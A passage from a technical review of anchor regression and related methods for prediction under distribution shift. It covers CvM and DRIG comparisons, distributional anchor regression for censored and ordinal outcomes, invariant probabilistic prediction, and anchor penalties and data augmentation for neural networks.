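The comparison with anchor regression uses linear predictors. The covariates are $X_1$, which causes the outcome, and $X_2$, which is an effect of it:

$$Y = 2X_1 + \varepsilon_Y, \qquad X_2 = \tfrac12 Y + \varepsilon_2 + 0.3A .$$

The anchor is $-1$, 0 or 1 with equal probability. Both noise distributions have two separate peaks, because the CvM penalty needs non-Gaussian data. In the test data, $A = 0$ and the effect of $Y$ on $X_2$ either changes sign, changes sign and doubles, or doubles while the noise triples. The table gives averages over 100 replications. DRIG, a related method, penalises the extra risk in shifted environments.

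| Method | Worst-case squared error | Distance from causal coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 13.85 | 0.856 |
| DRIG | 12.68 | 0.802 |
| Anchor regression | 6.56 | 0.370 |
| CvM, without the anchor | 4.22 | 0.053 |
| eCvM | 4.11 | 0.035 |
| DRIG with eCvM | 4.11 | 0.035 |
| Causal coefficients | about 4.01 | 0 |

Yang and colleagues ran each method at the hyperparameter value with the smallest average worst-case error on the test data, so the table shows the best that each method can do on its grid of values. It doesn't show how sensitive each method is to this choice. A user without test data from the shifted distributions would have to choose $\gamma$ or $\lambda$ another way, and Yang and colleagues have no data-driven rule for $\lambda$.

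A calculation with unlimited data suggests what the gap between anchor regression and CvM measures. The anchor loss is smallest at

$$b_2 = \frac{4.01}{6.525 + 0.12\,\gamma}, \qquad b_1 = 2 - b_2 .$$

At $\gamma = 1$ the distance from the causal coefficients is 0.85, which matches the table. The distance tends to zero as $\gamma$ grows, so anchor regression can reach the causal solution in this design, but it needs a very large $\gamma$ because the anchor produces only about 1% of the variance of $X_2$. If DRIG uses the environment $A = 0$ as its reference, its loss with unlimited data is identical to the anchor loss, yet its error in the table is almost twice as large. The differences must come from sampling noise and the grids of values. The experiment shows that the CvM penalty makes better use of a finite sample when the anchor is weak and the noise is far from Gaussian. The test shifts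 also change a coefficient, which the linear anchor theorem does not cover.

Yang and colleagues also predicted the activity of one gene from nine others in human cells, again with linear models. They trained on untreated cells and on cells with one of the ten genes suppressed. They tested on 50 environments with other genes suppressed, chosen because least squares fitted to the untreated cells did worst on them. With one training intervention, the worst-case squared error was 1.042 for anchor regression and 0.731 for eCvM. With all ten, it was 0.755 for anchor regression, 0.729 for eCvM, 0.688 for DRIG and 0.677 for DRIG combined with eCvM. These results also use the hyperparameters that did best on the test data. With no training interventions, the best $\lambda$ was the largest value on the grid in every repetition.

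## Distributional anchor regression for censored and ordinal outcomes

Except for the binary version of anchor boosting, the methods so far need the outcome to be an exact number. For a censored outcome, we know only a bound on its value. For example, a data set on Boston house prices lists every median price above 50,000 dollars as 50,000, and researchers in a hospital study may know only that a patient was alive at the last visit. An ordinal outcome falls into one of several ordered categories, such as no, mild and severe pain, with no fixed distance between them.

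Squared error handles censored and ordinal outcomes badly. Suppose prices are recorded only up to 50,000 dollars, and a model predicts 55,000 for a neighbourhood listed at that limit. The prediction may be exactly right, but squared error treats it as 5,000 too high and pulls it down. In a town where every price is at the limit, the anchor penalty makes this worse by pushing the average prediction towards 50,000. For ordinal outcomes, squared error requires assigning numbers to the categories, and a different assignment gives a different model.

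In *Distributional Anchor Regression*, Lucas Kook, Beate Sick and Peter Bühlmann replaced the squared error in the anchor loss with the negative log-likelihood, and the ordinary residual with a more general one. The model then predicts a whole distribution for the outcome instead of its mean.

### Transformation models

A transformation model writes the distribution function of the outcome as

$$F(y \mid x) = F_Z\big(h(y \mid x)\big).$$

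Here $F_Z$ is a fixed distribution function without parameters, such as the standard normal or logistic one, and $h$ increases with $y$. The function $h$ stretches the outcome's scale until the outcome follows the standard distribution, so fitting the model means estimating $h$. The normal linear model is the simplest example:

$$F(y \mid x) = \Phi\Big(\frac{y - \beta_0 - x^\top\beta}{\sigma}\Big), \qquad h(y \mid x) = \frac{y - \beta_0 - x^\top\beta}{\sigma}.$$

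In this example $h$ is a straight line in $y$, and the outcome is always normal with the same variance. Kook and colleagues use the more flexible $h(y \mid x) = h_0(y) - x^\top b$, where $h_0$ is a smooth increasing curve (a Bernstein polynomial, which is increasing whenever its coefficients are in increasing order). The covariates only move $h$ up or down, but because $h_0$ is curved, this also changes the spread and skewness of the predicted distribution.

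For an outcome with $K$ ordered categories, $h_0$ is a step function with levels $\theta_1 < \dots < \theta_{K-1}$, and the probability of category $k$ or lower is $F_Z(\theta_k - x^\top b)$. When $F_Z$ is logistic, this is ordered logistic regression.

An observation's contribution to the likelihood depends on how precisely its outcome is known. An exact outcome $y$ contributes the density $f_Z(h)\,h'(y)$, and an outcome known only to exceed $c$ contributes the probability of exceeding it, $1 - F_Z(h(c \mid x))$.

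### Score residuals

The anchor penalty needs a residual for every observation, including the censored ones. The score residual is the derivative of an observation's log-likelihood $\ell$ with respect to an added intercept. One replaces $h$ by $h - \alpha$ and differentiates at $\alpha = 0$:

$$
r = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \alpha}\Big|_{\alpha = 0} =
\begin{cases}
-f_Z'(h)/f_Z(h) & \text{for an exact outcome,} \\[4pt]
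f_Z(h_c)/(1 - F_Z(h_c)) & \text{for an outcome above } c, \\[4pt]
\dfrac{f_Z(h_l) - f_Z(h_u)}{F_Z(h_u) - F_Z(h_l)} & \text{for an outcome between } l \text{ and } u,
\end{cases}
$$

where $h_c$ is short for $h(c \mid x)$, and likewise for $l$ and $u$. A positive value means that the outcome was higher than the model expected.

The standard normal density satisfies $\varphi'(z) = -z\varphi(z)$, so in the normal model the score residual of an exact outcome is $h = (y - \beta_0 - x^\top\beta)/\sigma$, the ordinary residual divided by the standard deviation.

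In this example, the standard deviation is $5,000 and the data list a price as $50,000. The table compares the results when the model treats this as the exact price and as a lower bound.

| Predicted mean | Residual if 50,000 is exact | Residual if 50,000 is a lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 45,000 | 1.00 | 1.53 |
| 55,000 | −1.00 | 0.29 |
| 65,000 | −3.00 | 0.004 |

The first entry in the last column is $\varphi(1)/(1 - \Phi(1)) = 0.242/0.159$. This is the average scaled residual over all prices above 50,000, weighted by their probability under the model. A prediction far above the bound is consistent with the data, so its residual is almost zero.

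Cox regression, the standard model for the time until an event such as death, uses $F_Z(z) = 1 - \exp(-\exp(z))$ and $h(y \mid x) = \log \Lambda(y \mid x)$, where $\Lambda$ is the cumulative hazard, the total risk a patient has accumulated by time $y$. Let $\delta$ be 1 if the patient died and 0 if the patient was alive at the last observation. The log-likelihood is $\delta(h + \log h') - e^h$, and its derivative with respect to a constant subtracted from $h$ is $\Lambda - \delta$. This is the negative of the martingale residual $\delta - \Lambda$, the observed number of deaths minus the expected number, but the sign doesn't matter because the penalty squares the residuals. A patient who dies at a cumulative hazard of 0.2 has a martingale residual of 0.8, and one who is still alive at 1.5 has a residual of −1.5.

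With the logistic $F_Z$, the score residual for exact, censored and ordinal outcomes is the probability that the model assigned to outcomes below the observed one minus the probability that it assigned to outcomes above it. If a model assigns three ordered categories the probabilities 0.27, 0.46 and 0.27, the corresponding residuals are −0.73, 0 and 0.73. The residuals always lie between −1 and 1, however wrong the prediction is.

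### The distributional anchor loss

With $\vartheta$ for all parameters of the model, the loss is

$$L_\xi(\vartheta) = -\frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n \ell_i(\vartheta) + \frac{\xi}{n}\, \big\|\Pi_{\mathbf{A}}\, r(\vartheta)\big\|^2 .$$

At $\xi = 0$ this is maximum likelihood. In the normal linear model, the loss becomes, up to a constant,

$$\log\sigma + \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\Big\{ \frac1n\|\mathbf{Y} - \beta_0 - \mathbf{X}\beta\|^2 + \frac{2\xi}{n}\,\|\Pi_{\mathbf{A}}(\mathbf{Y} - \beta_0 - \mathbf{X}\beta)\|^2 \Big\}.$$

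When $\xi = (\gamma - 1)/2$, the expression in braces is the anchor loss, so the two methods give the same coefficients.

In this case the linear theorem extends to predicted distributions. If the data follow the linear structural model, the expected negative log-likelihood under a shift is an increasing linear function of the expected squared error, so its worst case over $C^\gamma$ is

$$\log\sigma + \frac{L_\gamma(\beta)}{2\sigma^2} + \text{constant},$$

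which is the population version of the distributional anchor loss. The best variance is $\sigma^2 = L_\gamma(\beta)$, the worst-case risk itself. In the first worked example, the predicted variance would be 0.80 at $\gamma = 4$ and 0.50 at $\gamma = 1$. The penalty thus widens the predictions as well as changing the coefficients.

Outside the normal linear model, the equality breaks down. Kook and colleagues assume that the anchors act linearly on the covariates and the hidden variables, and that

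$$h_0(Y) = X^\top b + B_{YH}H + M_Y A + Z ,$$

with $Z$ drawn from $F_Z$. The transformed outcome therefore follows a linear anchor model. If $h_0$ were known, the linear theorem would hold for the squared error in predicting $h_0(Y)$. But for a normal $F_Z$ the negative log-likelihood is half this squared error minus $\log h_0'(Y)$, and the average of that second term also changes when the anchor shifts $Y$. It is constant only when $h_0$ is a straight line. For other choices of $F_Z$ and for censored outcomes, the likelihood is not even quadratic on the transformed scale.

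Computation is also harder. For exact outcomes with a normal $F_Z$, the residuals are linear in the parameters and the loss is convex, so a standard convex solver finds the minimum. For ordinal and censored outcomes, Kook and colleagues use stochastic gradient descent, starting from the maximum likelihood estimate.

### What the proposition covers

As $\xi$ grows to infinity, the population loss forces the score residuals to be uncorrelated with the anchors. Proposition 1 in *Distributional Anchor Regression* shows that, for any parameters with this property, the mean score residual is the same whatever value the anchor is set to. This extends Bühlmann's result on residual-mean invariance, with the same assumptions and proof. The result therefore requires the mean score residual to be linear in the anchor, and for discrete anchors it is again guaranteed only at values that occurred in training.

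In Cox regression with hospitals as anchors, the result means that the expected number of deaths equals the observed number in every hospital, provided the mean residual is also zero overall.

Like Bühlmann's result, the proposition does not cover the risk, the higher moments of the residuals or any finite $\xi$. For example, if the outcomes in one hospital scatter around the predictions three times as widely as the normal model assumes, the mean score residual there can still be zero, while the average negative log-likelihood rises from 1.42 to 5.42.

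Even with valid instruments, the method does not recover the causal coefficients. For nonlinear models, instrumental-variable estimation relies on the condition $\mathbb{E}[Y - f(X) \mid A] = 0$, and Kook and colleagues point out that the condition on the score residuals is different, because these also reflect the curvature of the likelihood. A normal $F_Z$, one covariate and a binary instrument make the problem visible. Zero correlation then means

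$$\mathbb{E}[h_0(Y) \mid A = 1] - \mathbb{E}[h_0(Y) \mid A = -1] = b\,\big(\mathbb{E}[X \mid A = 1] - \mathbb{E}[X \mid A = -1]\big).$$

If $h_0$ is a straight line, this equation determines the ratio of $b$ to the line's slope, and this ratio is the causal effect. If $h_0$ can be curved, each curve gives its own $b$. Maximizing the likelihood then selects the curve and $b$ that fit best, and the best fit uses the hidden confounding.

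### The Boston housing experiment

The data cover 506 census tracts in and around Boston. The outcome is the median house price, the covariates include the crime rate, the average number of rooms and the nitric oxide concentration, and the anchor is the town. Kook and colleagues left out one town at a time, fitted the model to the other 91 and computed the average negative log-likelihood for the held-out town's tracts. They did this for four models over a wide range of $\xi$: the normal linear model, a model with a normal $F_Z$ and a curved $h_0$, a logistic model with a curved $h_0$, and the same logistic model with prices at 50,000 dollars treated as censored.

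Beacon Hill, Back Bay and North End were consistently the hardest to predict. Up to a certain strength, the penalty improved predictions for these three towns, but it worsened them for most of the others. In the normal linear model, $\xi = 1$ and $\xi = 10$ noticeably reduced the worst loss with little harm to predictions elsewhere, while larger values steadily worsened the average loss over towns. The penalty helped the two models with a curved $h_0$ and uncensored prices about as much. Treating the top prices as censored improved predictions for the three difficult towns, and the penalty then improved them slightly less.

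In the linear theory, $\xi = 10$ corresponds to $\gamma = 21$. But the towns are small (91 for about 500 tracts), so the effective strength in the normal model is only about 4.6.

Part of the gain may come from wider predictions rather than better coefficients. All three tracts in Beacon Hill are at the 50,000 limit, and the models with $\xi = 10$ predict flatter distributions for them, with more probability above the limit. A flatter distribution lowers the negative log-likelihood for large errors and raises it for small ones. For example, raising the standard deviation from 5,000 to 8,000 dollars lowers it by 2.3 for an error of 15,000 dollars and raises it by 0.4 for an error of 2,000 dollars. Wider predictions alone would therefore help a few difficult towns and hurt most of the others, and the likelihood cannot separate this effect from that of better coefficients.

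As $\xi$ grew, all coefficients shrank towards zero. The paper suggests that the town may be a weak instrument, with little influence on the covariates. However, in the models with a curved $h_0$, wider predictive distributions could also explain the shrinkage, because widening them multiplies both $h_0$ and $b$ by a factor below 1. A strong penalty favours ever wider distributions because, with far more towns than covariates, no choice of coefficients brings every town's mean residual to zero.

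### Simulations

Kook and colleagues also simulated four settings, two of them adapted from Bühlmann's earlier work. They compared quantiles of the negative log-likelihood over the test observations. The high quantiles represent the observations that are hardest to predict.

| Setting | Outcome | Anchors in training | Anchors at test time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Normal; an anchor also acts on it directly | Two, normal with variance 1 | Variance 10 |
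| Nonlinear | Steps plus a linear function of two covariates | Two, normal with variance 1 | Means around 10 |
| Instrument, continuous | Skewed; coefficient of $X$ is 0.3 | $+1$ or $-1$ | 3.6 |
| Instrument, ordinal | 4, 6 or 10 categories; coefficient of $X$ is 0.5 | $+1$ or $-1$ | 1, 1.8 or 3 |

The first two settings have 300 training observations and the other two have 1,000. Each test set has 2,000 observations.

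In the linear setting, the penalty with $\xi = 6$ (equivalently, $\gamma = 13$) improved all quantiles, with the largest gains at the highest ones. The test shifts have a second moment 10 times that of the training shifts, so they lie inside the set that the linear theorem covers.

In the nonlinear setting the shifts are far outside that set, but the model with a normal $F_Z$ and a curved $h_0$ still improved greatly at every quantile with $\xi = 6$. Kook and colleagues attribute this to the true function continuing as a straight line beyond the training data. Their own check supports this, since a normal linear model did worse than the flexible one without the penalty, but the two performed similarly with it. The medians of the flexible model's predicted distributions were also about as accurate as the predictions from anchor boosting with the combined linear and forest learner. For users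 who need only a point prediction, they still recommend the methods built for the mean.

The skewed outcome tests the flexible distribution more directly. Predictions at the new anchor value 3.6 improved as $\xi$ increased, although Proposition 1 gives no guarantee for a value that never occurred in training. The estimated coefficient moved away from 0.3, even though the anchor is a valid instrument. Part of the gap arises because the model fixes the noise variance at 1, while the hidden variable adds 0.2 to the true noise variance. Even with the right shape of $h_0$, the estimate would therefore be about 0.27.

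A normal linear model is wrong for this skewed outcome. With $\xi = 7$, it still did better than the correct model on the harder half of the test cases, except the worst one, but it did worse on the easier half.

For the ordinal outcome, the penalty's benefit depended on how new the shift was. When the anchor had a weak effect on the covariate in training (coefficient 0.5), larger $\xi$ improved predictions at anchor values of 1.8 and 3. When the effect was strong (coefficient 2) and the test value was 1, which had occurred in training, larger $\xi$ made predictions worse. The number of categories did not change these conclusions. The estimated coefficient was again biased. Kook and colleagues warn that an extreme shift can push nearly all outcomes into the lowest or highest category, which is most severe for binary outcomes.

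### Can a whole predicted distribution be robust?

Henzi, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Invariant probabilistic prediction*, study when the error of a predicted distribution can stay constant under shifts. Their main model is

$$Y = \mu^*(X) + \sigma^*(X)\,\varepsilon_Y ,$$

where hidden causes may make $\varepsilon_Y$ depend on $X$ in training. An intervention changes the covariates but does not alter $\varepsilon_Y$, whereas an anchor can also act on the hidden variables and the outcome. The target is the causal distribution, which is the distribution of $Y$ when someone sets $X$ to $x$.

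For point predictions with constant $\sigma^*$, the causal function $\mu^*$ is robust to every intervention on $X$, as the causal coefficients are in the linear case. The same holds for quantiles, with a loss that weights errors above and below the prediction differently. For the 90% quantile, the loss from predicting too low is nine times the loss from predicting too high by the same amount.

*Invariant quantile regression for heterogeneous environments* (2026) gives a related result without structural equations. It assumes that the $\tau$-quantile of the outcome given some subset of the covariates is the same linear function of that subset in every environment. The coefficients of this function minimise the worst-case quantile loss over all shifts that preserve this relationship. The distribution of the covariates can change without limit, but a hidden cause that shifts between environments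 will usually break the assumption.

Predicting a whole distribution requires a different loss. A strictly proper scoring rule, such as the negative log-likelihood (log score), has its smallest expected value only when the predicted distribution is the true one. Henzi and colleagues consider a model with normal noise in which the mean depends on one covariate and the standard deviation on another. They prove that if both functions take all possible values, no strictly proper scoring rule gives the causal distribution the same expected score under all interventions.

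Suppose a mean $M$ has a normal distribution with variance $\tau^2$, and $Y$ given $M$ is normal with mean $M$ and variance 1. If $M$ is unknown, the correct prediction for $Y$ is a normal distribution with variance $1 + \tau^2$. A forecaster who knows $M$ has a better expected score, because under a strictly proper rule the true distribution scores best in expectation. So the correct prediction cannot have the same expected score for every normal distribution, and in this model interventions on the covariates can produce every normal distribution for $Y$.

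The score can remain constant under a restricted set of interventions. For the log score, the causal distribution has the expected score

$$\mathbb{E}[\log \sigma^*(X)] + \text{constant},$$

so any intervention that leaves the average of $\log\sigma^*(X)$ unchanged leaves the score unchanged. In an example with $Y = X_1 + e^{X_2}\varepsilon_Y$, this average is the mean of $X_2$. Interventions that mix the two covariates, both with mean zero, more and more strongly do not affect the score. Under these interventions, the conditional distribution learned from the training data is the best prediction at first and then deteriorates. If an intervention instead fixes $X_2$ and raises it from −1.5 to −0.5, the log score of the causal distribution rises by 1, even though the causal distribution is then exactly the true one.

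Henzi and colleagues' method needs data from several environments with different interventions on the covariates. It minimises the average score plus a penalty on differences in score between environments. They prove that the estimator is consistent in parametric models where the data identify the parameters, give a rule for choosing the penalty weight, and test the method on simulated data and single-cell measurements.

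This penalty applies to the risk, which Proposition 1 for distributional anchor regression does not cover. But it assumes that all environments are equally hard to predict on average. If one hospital has noisier outcomes than another, even the causal distribution scores differently in the two, and the method can lower its penalty by predicting worse in the easier hospital. The intensive-care databases in the anchor boosting study differ in this way.

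### Predictions that adapt to the new covariates

If the covariates of the test data are available, a model can use them to adjust its predictions, instead of preparing for a worst case. García Meixide and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Predictive posteriors under hidden confounding*, do this for a linear outcome equation $Y = \beta^\top X + \varepsilon_Y$ with hidden confounding. In one dimension, their model for each environment is

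$$Y = \beta X + K(X - \mu) + \varepsilon' ,$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of $X$ in that environment. The coefficient $\beta$ is the causal effect, and $K$ captures what an unusual value of $X$ implies about the hidden causes. In a new environment, $\beta$ and $K$ stay the same and the new mean replaces $\mu$.

Suppose $\beta = 1$, $K = 0.5$ and the training mean is 2. Least squares then fits the line $1.5x - 1$. If the mean in the new environment is 5, least squares predicts 8 at $x = 6$, and the causal coefficient alone predicts 6. The adapted model predicts the correct conditional mean, $6 + 0.5 \cdot 1 = 6.5$.

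One training environment is enough to separate $\beta$ from $K$ if $\mu$ is not zero, because the outcome equation has no intercept and $\beta$ is therefore the mean of $Y$ divided by the mean of $X$. An unknown intercept would remove this information. With $p$ covariates, the mean vectors of the environments must span all $p$ dimensions.

García Meixide and Ríos Insua take a Bayesian approach, which yields a prediction interval for each new outcome and a test of whether a covariate is a direct cause. When the means are close to zero or nearly linearly dependent, the data can hardly separate $\beta$ from $K$, and ordinary estimates become unstable, while the Bayesian estimates stay close to the prior. In simulations with four sample sizes and three numbers of covariates, the intervals contained the true outcomes about as often as they should. The best result for ordinary least squares was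 comparable to the worst result for the new method.

These intervals depend on the model, since they are not guaranteed to hold over any set of shifts. The covariates may shift by any amount, but their covariance with the hidden error must stay the same. $K$ carries over unchanged only if the variance of the covariate also stays the same. If the influence of the hidden causes changes in the new environment, the intervals are centred on the wrong values, and more training data narrows them without correcting this.

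## Anchor penalties and anchor-based data augmentation for neural networks

Training neural networks with the anchor loss takes little extra code. A network is a function $f_\theta$ with many adjustable weights $\theta$. Most networks learn by stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a small random sample of the data, called a minibatch, and moves the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss on that sample. The anchor penalty can weaken because large networks often fit their training data exactly and because a minibatch may contain only a few observations per hospital.

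### One training step

Take a minibatch of $B$ observations with covariates $x_i$, outcomes $y_i$ and a $B \times q$ matrix $\mathbf{A}$ of anchor values. The loss on this batch is

$$L = \frac1B\Big[\|r\|^2 + (\gamma - 1)\,\|\Pi_{\mathbf{A}}\, r\|^2\Big], \qquad r_i = y_i - f_\theta(x_i).$$

1. Compute the predictions $f_\theta(x_i)$.
2. Subtract them from the outcomes to get the residuals $r$.
3. Project the residuals onto the batch's anchors. If the anchors are hospital labels, this replaces each residual by the mean residual of that hospital's patients in the batch.
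4. Compute the gradient and update the weights:
$$\nabla_\theta L = -\frac2B\, J^\top \big[\, r + (\gamma - 1)\,\Pi_{\mathbf{A}}\, r \,\big],$$
where $J$ holds the derivative of each prediction with respect to each weight.

Ordinary training uses $r$ in place of the bracket, which is the pseudo-response from anchor boosting.

No published experiment seems to train a network directly on this loss. Schneider, Goshtasbpour and Perez-Cruz (2023), in *Anchor Data Augmentation*, write it down for a general nonlinear function but train their networks on transformed data instead. The closest large application is the anchor boosting in *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, which uses trees. Durand, Varando and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-distribution robustness for multivariate analysis via causal regularisation*, add an anchor penalty to classical methods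 such as partial least squares and reduced-rank regression. Nobody seems to have measured how the penalty changes a network's errors under a shift, so the two difficulties below are derived only from algebra.

### Networks that fit their training data exactly

A large network can often fit every training outcome exactly, including the noise. All residuals are then zero, so the anchor penalty is also zero. As in boosting, a perfect fit minimises the loss for every $\gamma > 0$, so the set of optimal networks is the same for all these values.

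A network that memorises its training patients has no anchor penalty, but its errors on new patients can still differ systematically between hospitals. Suppose two hospitals have the same mix of covariate values, but outcomes are 1 above the overall average in one and 1 below it in the other. New patients resemble training patients from both hospitals, so the network's mean residuals on new patients are about $+1$ in the first hospital and $-1$ in the second, and the penalty computed on them would be about 1. Yang and colleagues note that anchor regression reaches an invariant predictor as $\gamma \to \infty$ if some predictor makes the anchor-projected residual zero. A network that memorises its data meets this condition on the training sample without being invariant on new data.

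If a model is linear in its weights and has more weights than observations, training from a given starting point that converges to a perfect fit ends at the same model for every $\gamma$. This is because every gradient step adds a combination of the rows of $J$ to the weights, and such steps can reach only one perfectly fitting model from that starting point. In most networks $J$ changes during training, so $\gamma$ may affect which of the exactly fitting networks the training finds, but no theorem describes how.

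One response is to stop training early. If the model learns all patterns equally fast, the part of the residuals that the anchors explain shrinks $\gamma$ times as fast as the rest. At $\gamma = 7$, when the rest has fallen to 37% of its initial size, the anchor part has fallen to about 0.1%. With further training both parts reach zero, so the difference disappears. The available evidence for early stopping comes from boosting, where protection against shifts also depends on stopping in time.

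Another response is weight decay, which adds $\lambda$ times the squared length of the weight vector to the loss, so that a perfect fit is no longer the minimum. A linear model shows what $\gamma$ then does. Minimising the sum of squares $\|T_\gamma(\mathbf{Y} - \mathbf{X}b)\|^2 + \lambda\|b\|^2$ gives

$$\hat b = \mathbf{X}^\top\big(\mathbf{X}\mathbf{X}^\top + \lambda\, T_\gamma^{-2}\big)^{-1}\mathbf{Y}, \qquad T_\gamma^{-2} = \mathrm{Id} - \big(1 - \tfrac1\gamma\big)\Pi_{\mathbf{A}} .$$

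The anchor penalty lowers the weight decay from $\lambda$ to $\lambda/\gamma$ for patterns that the anchors explain, and leaves it unchanged for the others. For example, suppose $\mathbf{X}\mathbf{X}^\top$ multiplies two patterns by 10, and the anchors explain only the first. With $\lambda = 1$ and $\gamma = 11$, the model leaves 0.9% of the first pattern and 9% of the second unfitted. With $\lambda = 0.01$, these shares fall to 0.009% and 0.1%, so $\gamma$ has almost no effect when weight decay is weak, and the two settings have to be tuned together. In the intensive-care study's linear models, the best $\gamma$ also depended on the weight of the elastic-net penalty.

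A third option is to compute the squared error on one part of the data and the penalty on another, where the residuals are real prediction errors. If the penalty uses the whole held-out part at once, it depends on those outcomes only through $q$ averages, so the network cannot memorise individual outcomes through the penalty. The network can still fit the noise in these averages, which is small only if the held-out part is large.

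In one setting the penalty needs no outcomes at all. Saengkyongam, Gamella and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-causal domain generalization*, assume that the outcome causes the covariates, as a disease causes symptoms, and that environments shift the covariates but not the outcome. The mean outcome is then the same in every environment, so the mean residual changes only because the mean prediction does. For a linear predictor with coefficients $\beta$, they minimise

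$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y - \beta^\top X)^2\big] + \gamma\, \beta^\top \mathrm{Var}(K)\, \beta ,$$

where $K$ holds the mean covariates of each environment. The penalty is the variance of the mean predictions across environments, and unlabelled data suffice to compute it. Here $\gamma = 0$ gives least squares.

They prove that the minimiser has the smallest worst-case squared error over environments whose shifts have a second moment exceeding the training average by at most $\gamma\,\mathrm{Var}(K)$. This guarantee covers shifts of finite strength but holds only for linear predictors. For other losses, they say the precise guarantee differs but the intuition remains. They extend the method to nonlinear models by applying a linear predictor to a learned representation.

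The same idea would help a network that memorises its labelled data. Its average predictions on unlabelled patients can still differ between hospitals, so the penalty need not vanish. But the idea assumes that the environment does not affect the outcome, which is false if some hospitals treat sicker patients than others.

### Noise in small batches

The second difficulty affects networks that do not memorise their data. Suppose the residuals in a batch are pure noise, independent with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, so the anchors explain nothing. The projection still captures some of the noise:

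$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\tfrac1B\|\Pi_{\mathbf{A}}\, r\|^2\Big] = \tfrac{\sigma^2}{B}\,\mathrm{tr}(\Pi_{\mathbf{A}}) = \frac{q\,\sigma^2}{B},$$

because the trace of a projection matrix is the number of independent anchor columns in the batch. With $q = 10$, $B = 64$ and $\sigma^2 = 1$, the expected penalty is 0.156. At $\gamma = 11$ the loss multiplies it by 10, so the penalty term is 1.56, more than the noise variance itself.

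Averaging over many batches doesn't remove this term, since every batch has the same expected excess. The loss now gives weight $1 + (\gamma - 1)q/B$ to ordinary noise and weight $\gamma$ to real differences between anchor values. The effective strength is the second weight divided by the first, and it can't exceed $B/q$. The table uses $\gamma = 11$, $q = 10$ and $\sigma^2 = 1$.

| Batch size | Expected penalty from noise | Penalty term in the loss | Effective strength |
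|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.313 | 3.13 | 2.7 |
| 64 | 0.156 | 1.56 | 4.3 |
| 256 | 0.039 | 0.39 | 7.9 |
| 1,024 | 0.010 | 0.10 | 10.0 |

Small hospitals caused the same problem in the linear model, but there the size of the whole data set mattered. If a network is trained on a million patients in batches of 64, the penalty is only as strong as it would be on a data set of 64 patients. The eICU database covers more than 200 hospitals. If the anchor were 200 equally large hospitals, a random batch of 64 patients would include about 55 of them, and most patients would be the only one from their hospital in the batch. The projection would then capture about 86% of the noise, and $\gamma = 11$ would act like a $\gamma$ of about 1.1.

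Larger batches help, as does drawing each batch from only a few hospitals. One can also remove the bias by splitting the batch into two halves with residuals $r_1$, $r_2$ and anchors $\mathbf{A}_1$, $\mathbf{A}_2$, and using

$$c_1^\top S^{-1} c_2, \qquad c_k = \tfrac{2}{B}\,\mathbf{A}_k^\top r_k ,$$

as the penalty, where $S$ is the second moment of the anchors over all the training data. The noise in the two halves is independent, so its product averages to zero, and on fresh data the expected value is the population penalty $\mathbb{E}[(P_A r)^2]$. The estimate can be negative in a single batch, and it is still zero for a network that fits the data exactly.

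### Anchor Data Augmentation

Data augmentation adds altered copies of the training examples, such as slightly rotated images. Schneider and colleagues' Anchor Data Augmentation (ADA) uses the anchor transformation $T_\gamma$ to make such copies for regression problems.

1. Sort the training observations into $q$ clusters with k-means, which groups observations that lie close together. The cluster labels serve as anchors.
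2. For each minibatch, draw $\gamma$ uniformly between $1/\alpha$ and $\alpha$, where $\alpha > 1$ is a setting to tune.
3. Apply $T_\gamma$ to the covariates and outcomes of the batch, and divide each row by the sum of its weights.
4. Train the network on the transformed batch with ordinary squared error.

With cluster labels as anchors, the weights in each row add up to $\sqrt\gamma$, and the transformation simplifies to

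$$\tilde x_i = \bar x + \frac{x_i - \bar x}{\sqrt\gamma}, \qquad \tilde y_i = \bar y + \frac{y_i - \bar y}{\sqrt\gamma},$$

where $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ are the averages of the observation's cluster within the batch. At $\gamma = 4$ every point moves halfway towards its cluster's centre, and at $\gamma = 1/4$ it moves to twice the distance. An observation that is alone in its cluster does not move.

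For a linear predictor, training on the copies is exactly anchor regression. The residual of a copy is $\bar r + (r_i - \bar r)/\sqrt\gamma$, where $\bar r$ is the cluster's mean residual, so the mean squared residual is the anchor loss divided by $\gamma$. Since $\gamma$ varies from batch to batch, the average objective is the anchor loss at a single strength, the harmonic mean of the values drawn:

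$$\frac{\alpha - 1/\alpha}{2\ln\alpha} .$$

This is 1.08 for $\alpha = 2$ and 1.35 for $\alpha = 4$, the largest value that Schneider and colleagues selected for their benchmark data sets. The method is therefore close to ordinary least squares in the linear case.

Transforming a network's input and then predicting is not the same as transforming its prediction. Suppose the true relation is $y = x^2$ without noise, and a cluster contains the points $(1, 1)$ and $(3, 9)$, with centre $(2, 5)$. At $\gamma = 4$ the copies are $(1.5, 3)$ and $(2.5, 7)$, but the true outcomes are 2.25 and 6.25. At $\gamma = 1/4$ the copies are $(0, -3)$ and $(4, 13)$, but the true outcomes are 0 and 16. The copies lie on the straight line through the two original points, so they miss the curve by 0.75 at $\gamma = 4$ and by 3 at $\gamma = 1/4$.

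Schneider and colleagues show with a Taylor expansion that the first-order errors cancel because covariates and outcomes use the same weights, which add up to 1 after the division in step 3. The remaining error depends on the curvature and shrinks with the square of the cluster's width. They illustrate this with a network fitted to 20 points on a cosine curve. The network's error was 0.097 without augmentation. With two clusters, it was 0.083, 0.124 and 0.470 for three increasingly wide ranges of $\gamma$. With more clusters, it fell to 0.069 and 0.079.

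Unlike the anchor penalty, the ADA loss does not vanish when the network fits its data exactly. In the example, a network that has learned $x^2$ perfectly still has a residual of 0.75 on the copies at $\gamma = 4$. This residual measures how much the network curves within a cluster, not differences between hospitals. ADA therefore acts as a smoothness penalty, which can help when data are scarce.

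### Can clusters be anchors?

Székely and colleagues require only that no arrow in the causal graph points to an anchor. A k-means label violates this requirement because it is a function of the covariates and therefore an effect of them. The linear robustness theorem does not apply to such labels, so Schneider and colleagues' remark that ADA "inherits the generalization properties from AR" (anchor regression) is unproven.

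For a flexible predictor, the penalty on such clusters has no effect in the population. Let $g^*(x) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X = x]$ be the ordinary regression function. Its residual has mean zero at every value of $X$, and therefore in every cluster. Write any other predictor as $g^* - h$. Its anchor loss is

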